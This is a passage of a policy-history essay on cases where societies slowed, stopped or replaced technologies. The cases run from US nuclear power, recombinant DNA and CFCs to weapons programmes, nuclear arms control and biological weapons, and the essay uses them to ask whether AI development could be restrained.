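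Another reviewer had become more hopeful that stigma could discourage dangerous research. In 2021 the reviewer had said they wished such research could be made embarrassing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, had answered that human psychology doesn't work that way. The reviewer now disagreed with Yudkowsky, citing the genetic engineering of humans, which many people find distasteful but another culture might have found exciting.

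Stigma is imprecise, and so are the laws it encourages. Grace doesn't see this as much of an obstacle, because even ill-informed rules can slow a technology down, and obstructing something takes far less understanding than making it work. She is probably right, but believers in one dial fear exactly these rules. She also hopes that narrow AI systems could keep helping medical research while the most dangerous work stopped, but that would require rules written by people who could tell the two apart.

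## Civilian technologies that societies slowed, stopped or replaced

Grace says that ill-informed rules can slow a technology. American nuclear power is the usual example of this, and of the harm such rules can do. No American utility started building a reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to *United States of America*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. For much of that time, power stations burned coal that reactors might have replaced.

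### Nuclear power in the United States

In the early 1970s American electricity demand was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in a decade, and utilities ordered dozens of reactors to meet it. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to 2 or 3%. At 2.5%, demand takes 28 years to double, so the utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for the rest. They cancelled about a hundred reactors between 1972 and 1982, and eventually every one ordered after 1973.

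Power companies were canceling reactors before the accident that people often blame, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists one reactor at Allens Creek in Texas canceled in 1976, two at Barton in Alabama in 1977 and two floating plants off New Jersey in 1978. The companies dropped all five before they had permission to build. Reactors ordered earlier kept opening, with 87 starting up between 1973 and 1987 according to the Congressional Research Service, so the industry looked healthy for years after new orders had stopped.

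The plants still under construction became very slow and expensive to build. The science-policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that reactors finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. The cost rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for reactors under construction at the time of the accident. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object to using them because interest matters most when construction takes a long time. At 10% a year, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and about 110% to one that takes fourteen.

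AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, attributes the rising cost of building nuclear plants mainly to stricter safety rules. New requirements were especially expensive to meet when they were imposed halfway through construction. Heninger isn't sure whether the NRC simply had no reason to care if anyone built a plant, or whether opponents deliberately drove up the cost. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes consumer advocates who opposed nuclear power by joining state utility commission proceedings to destroy the economic case for it.

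*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined a standard reactor whose design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, and found that 72% of the increase in its cost came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Federal cost records from 1988 attributed the increase to new safety rules and the companies' reactions to them, but also to poor planning and low morale. Interviews with skilled workers suggested that they got nothing done for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because bad management left them without tools or materials, or let crews from different trades get in each other's way.

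The containment building is the airtight shell around the reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. Safety also prompted some design changes, which they counted separately, so safety's full share is probably higher. The containment building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost and may not be typical. Even so, these findings are hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' claim that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive.

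Other countries built similar reactors for much less. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects cost figures for 349 reactors, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues from them that costs rose dramatically only in America. According to AI Impacts, South Korean plants cost about a quarter as much as American ones. Koomey and colleagues accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively, and Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that hardly anyone has independently checked the Asian figures. A fourfold gap is still too large to dismiss, and it suggests that much of the American cost was avoidable.

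The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the long halt largely to cheap gas and construction delays. Gas may explain why nobody ordered reactors in the 1990s, but it can't explain the cancellations of the 1970s, and federal law restricted the use of gas in new power stations from 1978 to 1987. Most likely, weak demand and expensive credit ended the orders, and regulation and bad management then made reactors too expensive to revive. The halt is therefore only partly a case of restraint, since many utilities would have given up their reactors even if nobody had worried about safety.

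### The coal burned instead

AI Impacts estimates the effects of supplying a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours (800 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, from different sources.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year | Climate damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 20,000 | $30 billion |
| Natural gas | 3 | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 20 | $0.1 billion |

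Most deaths from coal and gas are due to air pollution. Most nuclear deaths come from the evacuation around Fukushima, the Japanese plant where reactors melted down in 2011. AI Impacts also thinks that, under better rules, nuclear electricity could have cost $16 billion a year less than an equal amount of electricity from coal, but about the same as electricity from gas.

The harm therefore depends on which fuel the extra reactors would have replaced. In the 1980s it would mostly have been coal, and since about 2010 it might well have been gas. AI Impacts' figure for coal, 20,000 extra deaths a year for about a fifth of the country's electricity, may also be too high. America's 104 reactors supplied about that much electricity. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing them all with coal plants in 2005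 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give a much larger estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They calculate that the decline in nuclear construction after the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, has led to the loss of 141 million years of life in the United States and 318 million worldwide. If each death means ten lost years of life, AI Impacts' estimate of 20,000 deaths a year would come to about 8 million years since 1986, so their American figure is nearly twenty times larger. Part of the difference is that they assume far more reactors would have been built. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports that the world built nearly 400 fewer than earlier trends implied. Makarin, Qian and Wang's paper is preliminary, and they say that nobody should take the number literally.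 Chernobyl also can't have ended American construction starts, which had stopped nine years earlier.

Their evidence on politics is more useful. Fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the election cycle of the accident, although the estimate is statistically weak. Caution about new plants may also have made existing ones more dangerous, because countries built so few new reactors that utilities kept old ones running past their planned retirement, when accidents are more likely.

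*Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that nuclear power has missed its chance because it never became much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries did. AI Impacts counters that nuclear costs fell with practice until about 1970, when opposition and regulation began to limit how much practice builders got. That is plausible, but practice didn't lower costs much in America. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that in three of the four most common standard designs there, the first plant was the cheapest.

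European governments made the decision more openly. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed its four plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of those who voted in a 2011 referendum rejected it. Germany decided after Fukushima to close its reactors and shut the last in April 2023. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing the first half of them caused 1,100 extra deaths and cost $3.4 billion a year, while saving $0.2 billion on nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. Voters and politicians can evidently hold back a technology for decades, even when the estimated costs exceed the savings.

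### Recombinant DNA

Biologists imposed a much shorter delay on themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in some rodents, into bacteria of a type that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the signers, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

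The halt lasted seven months, until about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded in 1976. It began relaxing the rules within about three years, as the feared dangers failed to appear in experiments, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work.

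The rules did hinder research. In 1978 a Harvard team seeking the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed. The young company Genentech avoided the strictest requirements by assembling the gene from chemicals, and had bacteria making human insulin that same year. American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Since patients received the first product so soon, the episode can hardly have delayed progress by more than a year or two. Some of the letter's signatories, notably James Watson, later thought they had overreacted. But they were able to find that out with little delay, because researchers kept working and the funder kept changing the rules.

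Few people needed persuading in 1974. A small number of laboratories did the work, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

### Human cloning and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries went on to outlaw it. They never agreed on a treaty, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being.

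At first, the failure rate was reason enough not to clone humans. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and it would have been wrong to try that on women and babies. That reason has weakened since Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people badly want a clone, and infertile couples usually have other options, so laws and disgust have not had to hold back much demand.

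Editing embryos' genes is a harder test of restraint, because parents might want to spare their children a disease or give them an advantage. Grace finds it notable that countries have mostly not pursued it, even without an explicit agreement and although it might make them more competitive. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and doctors already had safer ways to protect such children from infection. Scientists around the world condemned him. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

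He Jiankui's experiment proves that disapproval can't stop everyone, but what followed suggests that it can deter imitators. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. This restraint may not last. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, although a decade earlier Congress had blocked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials.

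### CFCs and the ozone layer

Governments had to remove CFCs from an existing market that included refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs, and companies switched to other propellants or simple pumps.

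CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986. By then British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon went further, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them change. Countries in the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with those outside it, so staying out offered little advantage, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

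The treaty also survived cheating. After 2012 scientists detected new emissions of one CFC and traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the scientists published their evidence. The treaty's scientific advisers expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2101. Some of the substitutes for CFCs warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

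Hardly anyone had to go without a refrigerator when CFCs were phased out. DuPont and its rivals could sell replacements, just as makers of solar panels can sell an alternative to coal power. AI Impacts lists CFCs only as a plausible case of resisted temptation, and replacement is a better description.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the Earth to limit climate change, and the most disputed method is spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. No country has tried this at scale, although AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion, which even a middling country could afford.

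Scientists and activists have mostly restrained geoengineering research. Researchers planned to launch a balloon from northern Sweden in the summer of 2021, release a few kilograms of material and measure how the particles spread. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering* recounts that campaign groups, Greta Thunberg and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, strongly opposed the plan. The researchers never flew the balloon. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that an American city council shut down an experiment in spraying sea-salt mist. Critics there feared that small trials would lead to billionaires or single countries altering everyone's climate, and that the prospect of a cheap fix would distract people from cutting emissions.

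AI Impacts complains that opponents call the method unproven while blocking the experiments that could test it. The complaint is fair, but AI Impacts' own estimate is unproven too, because nobody can know that the benefit is worth trillions before learning what else the particles would do. AI Impacts isn't surprised that no country has acted yet, because the particles would work within months or years and warming hasn't become very expensive. So far, the main loss is probably the knowledge that the experiments would have produced.

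The restraint is weakening. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present these methods as an emergency remedy. Funding for reflecting sunlight nearly tripled in 2025, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere* by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that opposes geoengineering. The money included about €62 million from ARIA, a British government research agency, and €50 million for a private company, Stardust Solutions.

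### Vaccine trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to fall ill. In a human challenge trial, which takes about two months, they deliberately infect a few dozen volunteers. Congress created the present system of ethical review in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Review boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials. In 2020 about 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one for Covid, but researchers did not infect the first volunteers until 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

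AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster trials could have brought the Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months. It spreads total American losses from the pandemic, $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months, so two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. A second method, which compares deaths in the years before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000.

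Both figures assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. They would have had to grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that made volunteers only mildly ill, which AI Impacts says normally takes 12 to 18 months and at best eight. If they had started when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in mid-November. Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial on 9 November, so without preparations already in place, challenge trials might have saved no time. AI Impacts also considers skipping the preparation by exposing volunteers to sick people, which might have gained six months, but calls this very speculative.

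Its account of the review boards is more convincing. Boards face public blame when somebody dies in a trial they approved but little criticism when they delay a useful vaccine, and researchers can't appeal their decisions.

The same imbalance may explain why a ban on vaccines against strep A, a common throat bacterium, lasted so long. In the 1960s researchers gave an experimental vaccine to a small group of children, and a few developed rheumatic fever, the disease it was meant to prevent. The FDA banned such vaccines in 1979 and didn't repeal the rule until 2005. Grace compares this with the 500,000 people strep A kills each year. That number is far too high as an estimate of the deaths the ban caused, because nobody has brought a strep A vaccine to market in the two decades since the repeal, and researchers tested a new one in people around 2000, while the rule was still in force. But the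 ban did discourage work on a major disease for a generation because of one small trial.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about the dangers of mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, so they might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. Nobody can yet make such bacteria, and the warning estimated that they were at least a decade away. The scientists asked researchers not to create them, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

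Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her project. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to limit the research, and most opposed making a whole mirror organism. They disagreed about earlier steps, especially building a mirror ribosome, which would let chemists produce mirror proteins cheaply. Such proteins could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A limit on only the final steps towards a mirror cell would protect that research but leave less warning if somebody ignored it.

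As at Asilomar, the experts raised the alarm themselves before companies had much to lose. But they have less room for error, because nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium to test whether the fears were exaggerated, whereas Berg's colleagues could loosen their rules after seeing how modified bacteria behaved.

### What stops a valuable technology

AI Impacts concludes from its case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials that social norms were the main restraint, especially when regulators could enforce them. If Pfizer had infected volunteers without permission, it would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Scientists have the most influence while a technology is new, because politicians and the public look to them to say what is acceptable. Opponents can cite accidents and scandals such as Fukushima and Tuskegee for decades. Limiting a technology's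 use also slows its improvement, because builders get less practice, and the poor results then seem to justify the limits.

AI Impacts admits that some of this is speculative, and it doubts that norms would work as well for AI. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. AI Impacts also shares Bostrom's worry about a few people evading a ban, since a single AI system might be enough to endanger everyone.

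| Case | Main means | Duration | Cost of restraint | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Regulation, along with weak demand and delays | 36 years without a construction start | Possibly thousands of deaths a year | Widely seen as excessive |
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary halt, then funders' rules | 7 months, then about 5 years of strict rules | Small | Dangers overestimated, process often praised |
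| Human cloning | National laws and stigma | Since 1997 | Small | Widely supported |
| Heritable gene editing | Laws, stigma and one prosecution | Continuing | Unknown | Widely supported, but under challenge |
| CFCs | Treaty, trade limits and substitutes | Permanent | Modest | Right |
| Geoengineering | Stigma and local opposition | Decades, now weakening | Mostly lost knowledge so far | Disputed |
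| Covid challenge trials | Ethical review | About a year | Anything from no lives to many thousands | Disputed |
| Strep A vaccines | Federal rule | 1979–2005 | Unknown | Excessive, since repealed |
| Mirror life | Scientists' appeal | Since 2024 | Small so far | Too early to judge |

The restraints with the best reputations were ones that somebody was responsible for revising. The National Institutes of Health loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as the evidence came in, and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs. Nobody was similarly responsible for counting deaths from coal smoke or strep A, so rules that may have been reasonable at first stayed in place for decades.

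The cases in the table are less encouraging about profitable technologies. Cloning, gene editing and recombinant DNA had no large industry behind them when scientists and governments acted. DuPont could sell its customers another chemical, and the utilities could burn coal. Pfizer probably gave up some profit by accepting an ordinary trial, but for a few months at most. None of these cases involved several rich companies going for years without a product that each expected to be enormously profitable, with nothing to sell in its place.

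## Weapons programmes and the record of restraint between states

Governments have a stronger reason than companies to keep up with rivals, because falling behind may mean losing a war rather than losing customers. If countries have given up weapons anyway, then rivalry doesn't always prevent restraint, though the strength of this evidence depends on which weapons they gave up and what they kept.

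### Szilard and the fission papers

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933, while living in England as a refugee from the Nazis, he thought of a chain reaction, in which one neutron would strike an atom and release two more, which would strike other atoms. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

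In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Whether this could start a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. When the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard first appealed for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" But in March 1939, days after German troops marched into Prague, Fermi let Szilard and Edward Teller outvote him, and asked a journal to hold back Columbia's measurements. Physicists in Washington and Britain promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

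The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris, and in April Joliot cabled that he would publish. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also needed credit for his discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and he found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. A press report had wrongly suggested that the Americans were already publishing. His team's paper estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, the paper prompted official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

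A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, succeeded without government involvement. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use ordinary graphite. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks he was holding back the sensitive ones.

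It isn't clear how much this slowed Germany. Some historians think German officials knew that purer graphite might work but expected heavy water to be cheaper. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study Katja Grace wrote for that AI research institute, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Stopping publication could also give the secret away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

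Fear of Germany drove the secrecy, and nobody involved was giving up the bomb. Szilard helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that one was possible. The episode is evidence that scientists can hinder an enemy for a while, and that one laboratory that does not agree to take part can spoil the attempt. It is weak evidence about whether a country will do without a weapon it wants.

### The Baruch Plan

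In June 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to give them up eventually. The offer grew out of a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its expert advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from cheating. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would start far ahead in making bombs if the system broke down. The Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

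Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the offer, made it much tougher. He added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the great powers' veto in atomic matters. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium and about its scientific progress, both of which the Americans lacked. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both before the United States had decided whether to go ahead with the agreement.

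The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered the American plan with a proposal that countries destroy all their bombs within three months and punish their own violators, with the veto left in place. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the US Department of Energy's *international control*, an official history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

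Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the failure to put the atomic bomb under international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

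Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show him approving the wording of Soviet disarmament proposals while that programme continued. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Better diplomacy would therefore probably have changed little. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan's success would have required something like Stalin's early death or two powers of equal strength.

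Neither government would do without a weapon it considered decisive. The number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling about every 16 months.

### Countries that stopped short

Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons never got them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Broader counts of programmes undertaken or considered reach 38. Most countries that launched a programme succeeded, ten out of 17 (16 in another summary of Bleek's paper), or about 60%. More countries stopped before launching a programme than after.

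The countries that stopped had a variety of reasons.

| Country | How far it got | Main reasons for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bomb research until the 1960s | Cost to its other forces, opposition at home, hope of American help |
| South Korea | Secret programme in the 1970s | American threats to the alliance |
| Taiwan | Secret work until 1988 | American pressure after a scientist revealed it |
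| Argentina and Brazil | Uranium enrichment outside international inspection | Better relations, civilian governments, then inspection of each other |
| Iraq | Large secret programme | Defeat in the 1991 war, then forced inspection |
| South Africa | Six bombs | Fading military threat, isolation, approaching change of government |
| Libya | Bought equipment, no bomb | Sanctions and foreign pressure |

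South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It decided to do so in 1989 and finished in the early 1990s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over Soviet weapons left on their territory, but Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) doesn't count them as nuclear powers because they never had operational control. Ukraine gave up the weapons in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it anyway, which will make such bargains harder to repeat.

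Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, credits the slow spread of the bomb mostly to the United States, for creating a political climate that discouraged it. Kincade, writing for the US Air Force, thinks each country's own political decisions mattered at least as much. Each view fits some cases. American pressure was decisive in South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, but Argentina and Brazil stopped mainly because they no longer feared each other.

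Even civilian nuclear industries may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that reactors attract attention, so outsiders are more likely to detect a weapons programme pursued alongside them, and that a country with reactors has more to lose from sanctions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is harder to credit with restraining states in its first years. An essay on the history site Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective checks and several countries with active programmes stayed out. Iraq belonged to the treaty but hid its programme from inspectors, who visited only the sites it had declared. Still, only three countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1974, far fewer than officials feared in the 1960s.

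### Tests and stockpiles

The nuclear powers have limited their own weapons mostly where they had little to lose. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, and parents feared the radioactive fallout that scientists were finding in children's teeth. They did not agree on a complete ban, partly because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

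Testing therefore moved underground, where about three-quarters of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests took place. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of warheads. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so. Even so, only North Korea carried out nuclear explosions between 1999 and 2025. The main powers had less need to test because they already had tested designs and could study them on computers, and a strong norm against testing made it embarrassing.

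The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and had fallen 83%, to about 12,200, by early 2025. Inspection helped. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched, and a 1991 treaty extended inspections to long-range weapons. But the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended, when neither side expected the other to attack. Both kept more than enough warheads to destroy each other, so the ones they gave up were largely surplus. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

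### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Trials over the Pacific had shown that germs could infect animals across a large area, but he gave the weapons up mainly because they had little military value. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads hardly needed them. His advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Public disgust at the weapons made the decision easier.

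Nixon's example helped negotiators agree on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make only civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who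 directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The lack of inspection let the Soviet Union cheat and left the United States unable to prove that it had ended its own weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for America in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

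But inspectors might not have caught the programme quickly, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had exceptional powers, yet they needed four years to establish that it had made biological weapons. They did so partly by finding that Iraq had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

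The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a better record. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its stock and kept using chemical weapons. Inspection therefore makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Dust, giant bombs and rain

Several weapons that now sound terrifying were of little use to an army. In the 1940s and 1950s, American, British and Soviet researchers studied radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The material was awkward to make and handle, decayed in storage and harmed soldiers too slowly to stop an attack. The superpowers agreed on the outline of a ban in 1979 but never completed it. They had lost interest in the weapons long before, because ordinary nuclear bombs did more damage.

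In 1954 Teller, by then famous for his work on the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, had about one two-hundredth of that power. Horror may partly explain the lack of enthusiasm for Teller's design, but no military target required a bomb that large, and more accurate missiles soon made smaller warheads more useful. The case is weak evidence for restraint, even if Maas is right that people forget the weapons nobody built.

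From 1967 to 1972 the United States used weather modification in war, seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in the hope that rain would wash out the trails that supplied North Vietnamese forces. Nobody could show that it had achieved much, and the flights ended soon after newspapers revealed them. A treaty banning the hostile use of weather modification followed only in 1977, so the programme's end is explained by its doubtful value and bad publicity rather than by the treaty.

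### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Lists of examples of restraint often include a Japanese ban on firearms that supposedly lasted 250 years. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The American writer Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman.

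Historians of Japan dispute most of this. The shoguns controlled gunsmiths and restricted ownership, but they didn't abolish guns, and regional lords kept troops who used them. The historian David Howell describes farmers keeping many guns to protect their crops from wild animals. The guns improved little, and when American warships arrived in 1853 most were still matchlocks, fired with a burning cord. The best explanation is that the shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. Once foreign warships threatened them, Japanese leaders rushed to buy and make modern weapons. The Tokugawa case is therefore an example of gun control during a long peace, and provides almost no evidence about restraint between rivals.

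### Doubted weapons and decisive ones

States give up weapons they doubt they need far more readily than weapons they believe to be decisive. This judgement rests on a small number of cases, and it becomes circular if people call a weapon unimportant because a country gave it up. Evidence from before the decision is a better test. Nixon's advisers questioned the value of germ weapons before he renounced them, and Stalin had ordered an atomic bomb before Baruch made any offer.

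South Korea and Taiwan are the hardest cases for the rule, because both faced dangerous enemies and so had good reason to want a bomb. They stopped because they risked losing an American security guarantee that they valued more than a bomb. Nobody could have offered the United States or the Soviet Union a similar guarantee in 1946.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

Many researchers have looked to this history for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works, which covered the early control of new technologies, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

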